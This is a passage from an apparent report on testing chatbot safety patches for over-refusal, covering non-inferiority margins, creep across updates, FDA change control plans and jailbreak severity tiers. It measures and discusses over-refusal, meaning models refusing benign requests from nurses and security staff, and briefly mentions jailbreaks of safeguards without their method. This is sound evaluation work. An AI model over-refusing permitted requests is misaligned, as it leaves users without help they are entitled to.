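A developer may also build several versions of a patch and release whichever passes. If five candidates all raise over-refusal by exactly the margin and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 12%. With twenty candidates, it is about 40%. Candidates tested on the same prompts tend to pass or fail together, which lowers these figures, but the risk still exceeds the 2.5% for a single candidate unless they all behave identically.

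Testing each of the five candidates at the 0.5% level would keep the total risk within 2.5%, but would require about 49% more prompts for the same power. Choosing the best candidate on a development set and testing only that one on prompts reserved for the test requires fewer test prompts.

Reusing the test set is worse when the developer has read the failures. In the worked release test, the patched model newly refused 60 of 3,200 benign prompts and newly answered 44, and the patch failed. Suppose the developer then trains the model on 20 of the 60 refused prompts, and it learns to answer only those 20. On the same test set, the change in over-refusal becomes (40 − 44)/3,200, or about −0.1 percentage points, with an upper limit of about 0.4. The patch now passes easily, although users asking anything else get as many refusals as they did before the extra training.

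### Feng, Emerson and Simon's approval policies

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies creep in software that makes predictions from medical data. A manufacturer keeps proposing new versions, and an automatic policy decides which ones may replace the version in use. The paper treats this as online hypothesis testing, which means controlling errors across an open-ended series of tests that arrive one at a time. The manufacturer can propose anything, including changes that make the software worse. Even a well-meaning manufacturer can do this by accident, for example by simplifying a model to make it cheaper or by repeatedly overfitting its training data.

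Under their acceptability rule, an update must be non-inferior to the reference on every measure and superior on at least one. If a higher value of each measure m is better and ε is its margin, an update from version f to version f′ is acceptable when

m(f′) ≥ m(f) − ε for every measure, and m(f′) > m(f) for at least one.

This differs from the release rule for a safety patch only in that an improvement on any measure is enough, whereas the patch must reduce harm specifically.

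The rule does not by itself prevent creep. Suppose an update lowers one measure by 2 points and raises another by 1, and the next update does the reverse. With a margin of 5 points, each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1 point. Creep happens even more easily with safety patches, because the losses don't have to alternate between measures. Each patch reduces some new harm and so meets the superiority requirement, while helpfulness can fall every time.

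Feng and colleagues compared two simple policies. Reset requires each update to be acceptable compared with the version currently in use, while Baseline compares it with the first approved version. Both use a fixed 5% level for every test, and neither limits the errors that build up over the series of updates.

They then defined two error rates that a policy could limit. One is the bad approval count, which is the expected number of bad approvals in a recent window of time. An approval is bad if the update is unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier, so the count covers both creep and ordinary false approvals.

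The second error rate, a pair of ratios, suits a regulator who will tolerate an occasional drop if the software improves on average. It relies on benchmarks, which are approved versions that have proved superior to the previous benchmark with no margin for loss:

bad approval ratio = bad approvals / (1 + new benchmarks)

bad benchmark ratio = bad benchmarks / (1 + new benchmarks)

More real improvements therefore permit more errors. The researchers divided by benchmarks instead of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions that are acceptable to each other. (Strictly, their policy limits the expected numerator divided by the expected denominator.)

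### How the stricter policies work

To limit the bad approval count, Feng and colleagues test each proposed version against every version approved so far, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure. The tests of a single update need no correction for multiple testing because the update has to pass all of them, as with Berger's fabric standards.

The series of proposals needs a correction, so the policy has an error budget. In the simulations, the budget was 0.2 expected bad approvals per window of 15 time points, with one proposal at each. Divided evenly, it allows each proposal a false-approval risk of about 1.3%. Launching a set of tests uses part of the budget, which the manufacturer gets back when the tests drop out of the window. If the window were infinitely long, the manufacturer would never recover any of the budget, and the policy would eventually be unable to approve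 anything.

The policy for the two ratios uses the same tests but adds to the budget whenever the manufacturer establishes a new benchmark. Both policies check a proposal several times as data accumulate, with the kind of group-sequential correction described for rollouts. Both guarantees assume that the patient population stays constant and that every test uses data collected after the manufacturer proposed the version, so neither covers a developer who reuses old prompts.

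### What the simulations found

The simulated software sorted patients into two classes, and the researchers measured its sensitivity and specificity with a 5-point margin on each. They ran each scenario 50 times.

In one scenario, 200 proposals gradually deteriorated. Each was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measures took turns. The policies tested them on 200 new observations at the start and ten more at every step. In another scenario with 100 proposals, the software improved for the first 15, then alternately got worse and better in stretches of ten. Averages over the 50 runs were:

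| Policy | Gradual decline: updates approved | Final specificity / sensitivity | Rise and fall: updates approved | Final specificity / sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 78.7% / 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% / 69.7% |
| Reset | 8.9 | 71.9% / 71.5% | 2.7 | 80.1% / 80.1% |
| Baseline | 1.2 | 77.8% / 77.9% | 42.4 | 74.9% / 74.9% |
| Limit on bad approval count | 1.0 | 78.1% / 77.8% | 1.9 | 79.9% / 79.9% |
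| Limit on both ratios | 0.9 | 78.2% / 77.7% | 1.9 | 79.9% / 79.9% |

Under Reset, the software in the first scenario lost about 7 points on both measures over about nine updates, more than the 5-point margin. The two stricter policies, which use older reference versions than Reset and run stricter tests, almost eliminated the decline. Baseline tests at the same 5% level as Reset but did nearly as well as the stricter policies, so most of the protection probably came from the choice of reference.

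But Baseline did badly in the second scenario. Once the software had improved by 10 points, nearly any update was acceptable compared with the first version, and the policy approved 42 updates, including many that undid the improvement. Reset did best because the proposals in the declining stretches were worse on both measures, so they failed the requirement to be superior on at least one.

Stricter policies also delayed improvements in a third scenario, where the manufacturer retrained the same model on a growing set of data. Every policy that allowed updates ended at about 95% to 96% on both measures, but average sensitivity over the whole run was 82.5% under the stricter policies, 84.0% under Reset and 92.2% when the manufacturer could release every update untested.

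In a fourth scenario, each proposal was 4 points better than the current version on both measures, so a slow policy could not catch up by waiting for a larger improvement. The paper's text reports a 4% difference between the final versions under Reset and under the limit on ratios, but its table lists both at 80.2%. The averages over the run differ by only 1.3 points (77.0% and 75.7%).

In the third scenario, a policy that missed a small improvement could approve a larger one later. Safety patches are a harder case in one way, because delaying a patch against advice on poisoning, for example, leaves the danger in place.

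Feng and colleagues acknowledged that their two stricter policies could not limit errors indefinitely without greatly reducing average performance. They suggested that a fully automatic approach may therefore not be the answer, and that experts could instead carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

### When the population changes

The stricter policies failed when the ranking of the versions changed over time. In these simulations, performance rose and fell in waves, and every proposal was worse than the current version on average. The policies still worked when the current version and the proposal rose and fell together, but when they moved in opposite directions, bad proposals looked good at certain moments and the policies approved some of them. Under the policy that limited the number of bad approvals, sensitivity averaged 63.3% by the end of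 the run, compared with 77.3% for software that was never updated.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a policy that learns from monitoring data how readily to approve updates. It assigns weights to many strategies, some of which approve updates more readily than others, and shifts weight towards those that have performed well. The software can also abstain from a prediction for a fixed penalty, δ. If patients change only gradually, the average loss over the whole period, including penalties for abstaining, is at most δ + ε, where ε is again a margin. In simulations and on real data, the policy learned to abstain more when performance often dropped and to approve updates quickly when conditions were stable.

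This guarantee is much less useful for a chatbot. When a medical program abstains, a doctor makes the decision instead, but a chatbot that abstains from a nurse's benign question has over-refused it. If over-refusal is the loss being measured, abstaining is as bad as the worst outcome, so the limit offers no protection. Diverting the question to an older model would cause a smaller loss, but that loss changes with what users ask, and Feng assumes it is fixed. The method also needs correct labels for every batch of monitoring data, so people would have to keep labelling refusals for as long as the policy ran.

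### Change control plans for medical AI

Feng and colleagues were responding to a 2019 discussion paper in which the FDA proposed letting manufacturers update AI software under a plan it had approved in advance. The paper gave no specific designs for the tests. The FDA now authorizes such plans under its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that a plan has three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks, individually and combined. The manufacturer can then release the listed changes without a new submission if it follows the plan exactly. A change that is not in the plan or cannot meet the plan's acceptance criteria needs a new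 submission, as do most changes to the plan itself.

Under the December 2024 version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, the manufacturer specifies the study design, measures, statistical tests and acceptance criteria for each change. It should also explain how it will check that better performance in one area does not cause an unacceptable loss in another. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not release the change. It may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

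One of the FDA's examples resembles a safety patch with the goals reversed. The manufacturer of a hospital monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable wants fewer false alarms. The retrained software must reduce false alarms significantly while keeping its sensitivity within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. The FDA leaves the size of that margin blank, although it wants a real plan to state specific values wherever possible.

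The manufacturer should also test each new version against both the original device and the last modified one, which combines Baseline and Reset. This prevents a long decline below the original but does not fully protect improvements. Suppose a device improves from 70% to 80% sensitivity, and later updates each lose half a point. Each update would be within a 1-point margin of the previous version and no worse than the original, so both comparisons would allow sensitivity to fall back to 70%. Comparing each new version with every earlier version, or just the best one, would prevent this.

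The starting point can also move between applications. When a device is cleared because it resembles an earlier one, the manufacturer must compare it with the earlier device as it was before any changes under that device's plan. Once the agency has cleared a later version that includes those changes, manufacturers can compare against that version instead. Agency staff review the later version when they clear it, which is roughly the periodic expert review that Feng and colleagues suggested.

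Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues counted 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, and 83% of the plans reported a protocol for the changes. But regulators are increasingly interested. An international forum of device regulators has finalized principles for adopting such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate generative AI medical devices before release and monitor them afterwards.

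A chatbot developer could write a similar plan, but would struggle to list the changes. Unlike a manufacturer, which knows it will want fewer false alarms, a developer often learns of a new way around its safeguards only when someone uses it. The plan could instead list kinds of change, such as retraining a classifier to block a newly reported technique, and set the tests for each kind in advance.

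### A fixed reference version

The simplest safeguard for a chatbot developer is to keep January's model and test every later version against it with the same 1-point margin. If each patch lowers helpfulness by half a point and the test uses 9,400 prompts, the first patch still passes about 80% of the time. The second brings the total loss to 1 point and passes 2.5% of the time, and the third almost never passes. As later versions diverge from January's model, the test needs more prompts, in proportion to the discordance (the share of prompts on which the two models' results differ).

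Baseline fails in the second scenario because January's model becomes too easy to match if the developer makes the chatbot more helpful in spring. The developer can fix this by replacing the reference whenever a new version proves more helpful without being less safe, and never replacing it with a less helpful one.

A policy change can make comparisons with an old reference model misleading. Suppose the developer decides in June to allow requests to look for software vulnerabilities, which make up 2% of the test prompts. The reference model from January refuses them all, and those refusals now count as over-refusals. A new version that answers them starts with a 2-point advantage, so it could over-refuse almost 3 points more of the test set on other subjects and still be within the margin. The developer should exclude prompts whose correct answer has changed from the comparison and test them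 separately.

Changes in traffic are less of a problem as long as the developer can still run January's model, with its filters and system instructions, on today's requests. But the old model may be unable to handle requests that depend on newer features, and the developer can't use it as a comparison for those requests.

### A yearly loss budget

A developer could instead allow a total helpfulness loss of, say, 1 point a year and deduct each patch's loss from that total. (This limit applies to helpfulness, unlike the error budget in the simulations.) Dividing the total equally among twelve patches would give each a margin of 0.083 points. Each test would then need about 340,000 prompts, 144 times the 2,350 needed for a 1-point margin.

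Deducting each patch's estimated loss from the budget badly understates the total loss, because patches that pass tend to be those whose estimates are low by chance. In the 2,350-prompt test, a patch passes only if its estimated loss is below about 0.3 points. Among patches with a true loss of 0.5 points, those that pass have an average estimated loss of only about 0.08. The developer could release twelve of them and record a total loss of about 1 point when the true loss is 6. To keep to a budget, the developer therefore needs a new measurement after each approval, most reliably a direct comparison with January's model.

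The budget also goes out of date as traffic changes. The patch in the earlier example raised over-refusal by 25 points on drug-dose questions, but raised the overall rate by less than 0.4 points because those questions were 1.5% of the test set. If several hospitals sign up and the share rises to 6%, the same patch raises the overall rate by 1.5 points, but the recorded loss stays the same. The developer would have to recalculate every past deduction with the new mix of requests. A change of policy may also alter which refusals count as losses, so that some past deductions no longer apply and some refusals that were not losses in January have to be deducted.

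### Fresh test prompts

If each test uses newly written or sampled prompts, a patch can't pass just because someone tuned it to the old ones. The FDA doesn't forbid reusing test data, but it asks manufacturers who plan to do so how they will avoid bias from what they learn about the data. New prompts don't prevent creep, since a half-point loss is within a 1-point margin on any set of prompts.

Sampling test prompts from recent traffic can hide a loss of helpfulness, because users who keep getting refusals stop asking. If a March patch makes the chatbot refuse certain questions, a sample of April's traffic will contain fewer of them. The developer can avoid this by fixing each subject's share of the test set in advance, writing new prompts to fill it, and updating the shares on a set date. After a policy change, old and new prompts may also be labelled under different rules, so the developer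 should compare two versions of the chatbot only on prompts labelled under the same rules.

### Winning back lost helpfulness

The developer could also require that, once the chatbot has lost a set amount of helpfulness since its best version, the next release must recover some of it. This is the only one of the four safeguards that can reverse a loss. It also lets the developer release an emergency patch immediately, even if the patch makes the chatbot much less helpful, and repair the loss later. Anthropic did something like this informally when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked and cut those diversions in August.

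If the true fall in over-refusal is 0.5 percentage points and 3% of verdicts change, the developer needs about 9,400 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that over-refusal has fallen. The repaired version also has to pass a non-inferiority test on harm against the safest earlier version. Otherwise the developer could loosen the model to regain helpfulness, tighten it again with the next patch, and lose a little safety and helpfulness each time, as in the gradual-decline scenario.

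A developer can meet the requirement without making the filter more accurate if the policy changes or if more users begin asking questions the chatbot never refused. A gain in one subject also may not help the people who lost out in another. If a patch made the chatbot refuse nurses' questions, the developer should have to restore helpfulness on those questions, under the policy that applied when the patch was released.

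## Setting a margin for over-refusal: methods and figures in use

A developer who tests every patch against January's model still has to decide how much a patch may reduce helpfulness. The margins of 0.5 and 1 point in the earlier examples were illustrative, and published figures are hard to find. Singh's audit of compression claims found no declared margin in any of its 16 sources. Anthropic's 2025 work on classifiers is a partial exception because it included stated limits on false positives.

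### Limits used for tuning

Sharma and colleagues had to decide how suspicious their classifiers should be before blocking an exchange. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that stopped the most jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) within three limits:

- On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points of false positives.
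- On single-turn WildChat requests, the whole system could have at most 5% false positives.
- On OR-Bench, the classifiers could add at most 5 points.

The second limit also counts the model's own wrongful refusals, so if the model alone wrongly refused 3% of these requests, the classifiers could add only 2 percentage points. The OR-Bench limit is ten times as high as the first, which is reasonable for prompts that look dangerous and are rare in ordinary use. The researchers don't explain the numbers where they set out the limits.

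A limit on the estimated increase in refusals is a weaker requirement than a non-inferiority test. Suppose a developer tries a filter on 10,000 benign conversations. A limit of 0.5 percentage points on the estimate allows 50 new refusals. A non-inferiority test with the same margin allows only 36, because the upper end of the confidence interval has to be below 0.5 points.

This difference matters more when researchers search for the best thresholds. A stricter classifier stops more jailbreaks but also flags more benign requests, so the search tends to end just inside the first limit it reaches. A setting chosen that way has no better than an even chance of meeting the same limit on new conversations. The researchers later measured a rise of 0.38 points on Claude.ai traffic. That estimate was below 0.5, but the upper end of its interval was not.

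Tuning to an estimate does no damage if the developer then runs the release test on fresh data. Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, reduce harmful tool use by shifting a model's internal activity. They used 17 scenarios to choose a shift strength that would preserve legitimate tool use, and 40 others for the final test. In one model, the method cut unsafe actions in Arabic by about 22 points, but they checked legitimate tool use only in English, so the effect on legitimate use in Arabic is unknown.

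### Over-refusal in system cards

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, a document of test results published in September 2026, reports over-refusal rates on benign prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages, nearly all with intervals. On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% (±0.06) of the prompts, compared with 0.59% (±0.08) for Fable 5. If the replies were independent and these are 95% intervals, each rate is based on roughly 35,000 replies. A test of that size could support a margin well below half a percentage point.

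The card also contains something close to a test of a safety patch. Anthropic ran each model twice, once with no system instructions and once with those that Claude.ai adds, which include safety instructions. We can calculate what the instructions gained and cost by subtracting one set of results from the other:

| Model | Fall in harmful responses (points) | Rise in over-refusal (points) | Approximate 95% interval for the rise |
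|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 4.9 | 0.34 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.2 | 0.38 | 0.30 to 0.46 |
| Fable 5 | 2.6 | 0.58 | 0.50 to 0.66 |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.84 to 1.06 |

With a margin of 0.5 points, the instructions pass for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 and fail for the other two models. With a margin of 1 point, they fail only for Sonnet 5, and narrowly. The intervals treat the two runs as separate samples. A paired analysis would probably narrow them and might let Sonnet 5 pass. Anthropic ranks the models in the over-refusal table but doesn't say what rate would have been too high, so a reader can't tell whether a rise of 0.95 points was acceptable.

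The card's results also exclude the classifiers that Anthropic uses in production, so they don't cover the diversions that Fable 5's users complained about. Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign prompts when run without system instructions, but it refused some on Claude.ai. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions about its own alignment tests that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and the same applies here.

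Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 reports that, on cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, the model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but over-refused more often. Anthropic called these results "more mixed" but gave no rule for judging the trade-off, and without a margin for over-refusal, a developer can say little about whether such a trade-off is acceptable.

### Counting affected users

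A developer can choose a margin by converting it into a daily number of additional over-refusals. If a chatbot receives 100 million requests a day and nearly all are benign, a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the over-refusal rate means about 500,000 more over-refusals every day. That number sounds much worse than "half a point" and is easier to picture.

Multiplying the test-set rise in over-refusal by daily traffic gives the number of extra refusals only if the test set resembles real traffic. Suppose a quarter of the test prompts are on sensitive subjects, compared with 2% of real requests, and the patch affects only those. A rise of 0.5 points on the test set is then a rise of 2 points on sensitive requests. At 100 million requests a day, that means 40,000 extra refusals a day rather than 500,000.

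The count also depends on how many requests a company receives. The same patch would make a startup with 10,000 requests a day refuse 50 more of them, but each of its users is as likely to be refused as a user of the larger chatbot. If both companies capped the count at 5,000 a day, the startup could refuse half of its users' requests. Companies therefore have to set the margin as a rate, though a count is useful for explaining it.

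Some lost requests matter more than others. A programmer who gets an answer from a slightly weaker model may lose nothing, while a nurse who gets no answer during a night shift may lose a good deal. It would help to divide the 500,000 lost requests into those that users got answered by rephrasing, those that a weaker model answered adequately and those that were never answered.

### Keeping part of an earlier gain

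Drug companies often let a new drug be worse than the old one by up to a fraction of M1, the old drug's benefit over a placebo. M1 is useless for over-refusal, but a developer could use a recent improvement instead. On Claude.ai, over-refusal fell by 0.25 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If the next patch has to preserve at least half of that gain, the margin is about 0.12 points. If the gain is taken as 0.15 points, the low end of its interval, the margin is 0.075 points.

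This method protects progress that users have already noticed, but it gives a larger margin to a chatbot that started out worse. If a chatbot diverted 40% of health questions at launch and now diverts 6%, half of that gain is 17 points, so the next patch could raise diversions to 23%. A chatbot that diverted 6% from the start would get no margin, because it has no gain to give back. The European Medicines Agency's objection to using fractions as a clinical justification applies fully here. A fraction can serve as an extra limit alongside a margin justified by what users need.

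### Borrowing a figure from another field

In *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026) test whether a detector of faked voices is equally accurate across different kinds of speech and speakers. They require the whole 99% interval for the difference in accuracy to lie within 2 percentage points of zero, and justify this margin by comparing it with those of three clinical trials, which were 3.5, 8 and 12 points.

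The trials' margins were for different outcomes: 3.5 points for blood clots or death, 8 points for children who needed more antibiotics, and 12 points for control of HIV. We can't use them to decide how much worse a voice detector may be for one group of callers. The detector was wrong only 1.7% of the time overall, so 2 points is more than its entire error rate.

In one comparison, the detector was right 98.7% of the time for speakers from the eastern United States and 97.7% for those from the west. The interval for the difference, 0.3 to 1.7 points, is inside the 2-point margin, so the groups count as equivalent, even though the error rate was about three-quarters higher for western speakers. A developer who used the same margin for a chatbot that refuses 0.34% of benign prompts would allow that rate to rise almost sevenfold.

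A threshold chosen for another purpose can also be unsuitable as a margin. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) decided beforehand that a fall of 4 points on an image benchmark would count as evidence that training had damaged a model. One method lowered the score by 7.6 points, while two controls lowered it by 0.3 and 0.2. The threshold separated damage from noise, but it would make a poor non-inferiority margin because a loss too small to count as evidence of damage can still be too large to accept.

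Borrowing a margin is easiest to defend when the earlier figure covered the same kind of loss for the same kind of user. For example, if a hospital has already agreed with one chatbot supplier that 1% of its nurses' questions may fail, it could reasonably ask the same of another supplier.

### Noise and budget

Müller and colleagues also defend their margin by comparing it with chance variation. When they randomly split groups of 2,560 recordings in half, some intervals for the difference between the halves extended past 2 points, though there was no real difference. They conclude that the margin is demanding because it is close to the noise floor. But the noise shrinks as the number of recordings grows, and when they randomly split all 10,240, the interval was only −0.5 to 0.9.

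A margin based on noise gets wider as the test gets less precise. With 3% discordance and 90% power, a developer with 500 benign prompts could support a margin of about 2.5 percentage points, and one with 50,000 could support about 0.25. A user, such as a nurse, has no reason to accept ten times the loss in helpfulness because the developer tested fewer prompts.

The cost of running the prompts is also a poor excuse. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens. At 500 tokens per reply, 50,000 replies would cost about $1,000 for each version, or more if the model reasons at length first. Grading is more expensive, since people who spent a minute on each pair of replies would need over 800 hours. A developer who can't afford that should keep the margin and report that the test was too small for it.

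### Weighing harm prevented against help lost

The most principled method is to ask when the patch does more good than harm. Let q be the share of requests that are harmful in the way the patch targets, Δ the fall in the harm rate, C the cost of one forbidden answer and L the cost of one over-refusal. If nearly all requests are benign, the patch breaks even when the rise in over-refusal is

M = q × Δ × C / L.

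Suppose one request in a million is a serious attempt to get poisoning instructions, which is 100 a day for the large chatbot. The patch cuts the harm rate from 12% to 2%, which prevents 10 forbidden answers a day. If it also raises over-refusal by 0.5 percentage points, it adds 500,000 over-refusals a day. The patch then does more good than harm only if one forbidden answer is worse than 50,000 over-refusals.

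That trade-off may be reasonable. If each over-refusal wastes a minute, the 50,000 over-refusals for each forbidden answer prevented waste about 830 hours. If one forbidden answer in a thousand caused a death, preventing that death would take about 95 years of other people's time. Many people would consider that a roughly even trade, but the calculation leaves out any patient who comes to harm because a nurse got no answer.

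The break-even margin is also very sensitive to these guesses. It falls to 0.05 points if one request in ten million is a serious attempt, and rises to 5 if one in 100,000 is. Few developers could estimate q to within a factor of ten, let alone C. Still, a developer who writes down these guesses gives critics something more specific to dispute than a general assurance about safety.

The harm test can also distort the calculation. Without system instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses more often than Opus 5, mostly on illegal drugs. In one case Anthropic describes, the model declined to name an injection dose and then explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades such replies as harmful to catch more kinds of failure. A patch that removed only these replies would lower the measured harm rate considerably but prevent very little harm, so C should reflect what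 the removed answers contained.

### May a severe danger justify a larger loss?

The European Medicines Agency holds that a company can't justify a wider margin in advance by saying it expects its product to be safer. The opposing view is that harm and helpfulness should be weighed together from the start, and that a serious enough danger justifies losing a lot of helpfulness.

Anthropic followed the second view when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked. It argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. That argument is stronger for a launch than for a patch. Nobody had Fable 5's help with biology before the launch, but a patch to a model in service takes away answers that people already rely on.

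As with drugs, applying the wider margin only when the patch also passes its harm test resolves part of the disagreement. The rest is about how severe the danger is, which no set of prompts can measure. A test can show that the harm rate fell from 12% to 2%, but not that any of the blocked answers would have hurt someone.

A developer may restrict help without being sure how severe the danger is. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's explanation of the safeguard that quietly weakened Fable 5's help with building AI models. The company was concerned about speeding up AI development overall but "uncertain about the severity of these risks". If a more severe risk can justify a wider margin, a developer needs a way to rate severity before knowing how much the patch reduces helpfulness. Otherwise, the developer could raise the rating afterward to justify a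 patch that refuses too much.

### Severity tiers

Anthropic published a draft scale in 2026 for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they didn't already have is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores.

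Anthropic uses the scale to decide how urgently to respond, not to set margins, but a developer could attach a margin to each level. For example:

| Severity of the danger | Margin for over-refusal | How long it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | 0.5 points | Permanently |
| High | 1 point | 30 days |
| Critical | 2 points | 14 days |

After the deadline, the patch must meet the ordinary margin of 0.5 points. These numbers are invented, and a developer would have to justify its own numbers.

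On Anthropic's scale, reviewers may raise the calculated level at their discretion but may never lower it. This is sensible when the level decides how fast engineers respond, but if it also sets the margin, each discretionary increase lets the developer refuse more legitimate requests. The margin should therefore be based on the calculated level, before any increase by reviewers.

The rating also changes over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that helped a model discover the software flaw Log4Shell would have been serious in December 2021. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. A wide margin that was justified when a patch was released may not be justified a year later, which is another reason to set a deadline.

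### One emergency patch under both views

Suppose users are sharing a prompt that makes a chatbot write working ransomware, and criminals have already used the ransomware against hospitals. The developer rates the danger as critical and has a patch ready within hours.

For jailbreaks of this severity, Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms their severity. Releasing first is reasonable here, but the developer can still run a quick check. If forbidden answers to 200 harmful requests fall from 80 to 4, the improvement is unmistakable. If the patch newly refuses none of 300 benign prompts, the true rise in over-refusal is probably below about 1.2 percentage points. A check this small provides limited evidence, but it would expose a filter like Anthropic's early prototype, which refused 44% of traffic.

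The developer runs the full test while the emergency patch is in service. The test has to compare the patched model with the version from before the emergency, or any helpfulness lost to the patch becomes part of the new baseline. A margin of 0.5 percentage points requires about 12,600 benign prompts if the two versions differ on 3% of them, with one refusing and the other answering. A 1.2-point rise in refusals, with an interval from 0.9 to 1.5, would exceed that margin.

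Under the European view, the margin remains 0.5 points, so the patch has failed. Its safety benefit has also been proved, so the person responsible may weigh both results and decide that the benefit outweighs the loss. The patch can then stay as a recorded exception attributed to a named person. Under the opposing view, the margin for a critical danger is 2 points, so the patch passes without an exception.

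The patch stays in service under either rule, at least at first. The rules differ more if the developer misjudged the danger, for example if several weaker models are found a week later to write the same ransomware. Under the second rule, the patch passed because of a rating that no test had checked. Under the first, the rating affected only the exception, which the person who signed it can withdraw.

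The second view seems right during the emergency, because people will soon stop respecting a rule that fails an obviously necessary patch. The European view seems right for whatever stays in place afterwards. The deadline makes it possible to use both. If over-refusal rises by 1.2 points for 14 days, the large chatbot wrongly refuses about 17 million more requests, compared with about 440 million if the rise lasts a year. The developer has two weeks to narrow the filter until it meets the ordinary margin or to justify an extension in public.

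In June 2026, Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. The US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's tests found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the technique would probably rate very low on the severity scale the company later proposed. A margin based on severity would therefore have allowed the new classifier few extra false alarms. But severity tables for jailbreaks don't cover the choice Anthropic faced, which was between a patch that refused too many harmless requests and not offering Fable 5 at all.

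Axios reports that Anthropic described its safeguards that June as deliberately conservative at first and said improvements would follow. Large improvements came in August and September. If Anthropic had also stated a deadline and a margin, users could have checked whether it kept its promise.

### Separate margins for clinicians and security staff

An overall margin gives specialists little protection, because refusal rates can differ greatly between fields. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, found that Fable 5 fell back to the older model on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

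The obvious remedy is a separate margin for each group that depends on the chatbot, but estimates for small groups are less precise. In Anthropic's card, the interval for the overall change in over-refusal between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 extends about 0.1 points on each side of the estimate. For benign questions about suicide and self-harm, the change was 0.02 points, with an interval from about −0.45 to +0.49. The evaluation can therefore rule out any overall rise, but not a rise of 0.4 points on this subject.

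It isn't clear whether specialists should get a tighter or looser margin. They depend on the answers more than other users, which argues for a tighter one, but their questions are also closer to the dangerous ones, so a filter that never refuses them will probably miss real attacks. The best solution may be to set the margin by task. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories and treats log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart to study it as benign. A developer could allow almost no loss of helpfulness on these tasks and accept more on low-risk "dual use" work, such as scanning public systems, which helps both attackers and defenders.

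Anthropic classes penetration testing, where companies hire people to break into their systems, as high-risk. Fable 5's classifiers block it by design until Anthropic has better ways to identify legitimate users. Under Anthropic's policy these refusals are correct, so they don't count as over-refusal and no margin limits them. Anthropic should at least report them separately.

Verified access can reduce the loss from over-refusal. Organizations in security or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos, the same model as Fable with looser safeguards. That is a good reason to tolerate somewhat more refusals in the general product, but only where the affected users can get access. A nurse at a small clinic or a freelance analyst may not belong to an eligible organization, so the developer should test the general product as those users experience it.

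Developers sometimes group users by suspected risk. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. If few users are flagged, the extra refusals will barely change the overall refusal rate. Some of the flagged users will be security analysts whose ordinary work looks suspicious. A developer that does this should run the benign test set again with the flag on and set a separate margin for the result.

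### Who should choose the margin

Neither the developer nor the team that built the patch should choose the margin alone. The developer may set it too tight because refusals drive away customers, or too loose because a notorious misuse could bring lawsuits or export controls. The team has an interest in seeing its patch pass.

Clinicians and security analysts know best how much harm a refusal does. The developer could show a group of nurses 1,000 typical questions with 5, 10 or 20 of the answers withheld, and ask at what point they would stop relying on the chatbot. It should decide before the test how to combine the nurses' limits, because choosing a method afterwards could let it choose whether the patch passes. If five nurses name limits of 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 5%, for example, the median is 1% and the strictest is 0.5%.

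But nurses can't judge how likely a poisoning is, and a poisoner's potential victims aren't among the chatbot's customers. Safety specialists should therefore rate the severity separately, without seeing the over-refusal results. Anthropic already consults outsiders about what to block and how serious a jailbreak is. It asked internal and external experts for comments when it rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, and it is drafting the jailbreak scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It should also consult outsiders about how much legitimate help users may lose.

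### Reporting the smallest margin the data support

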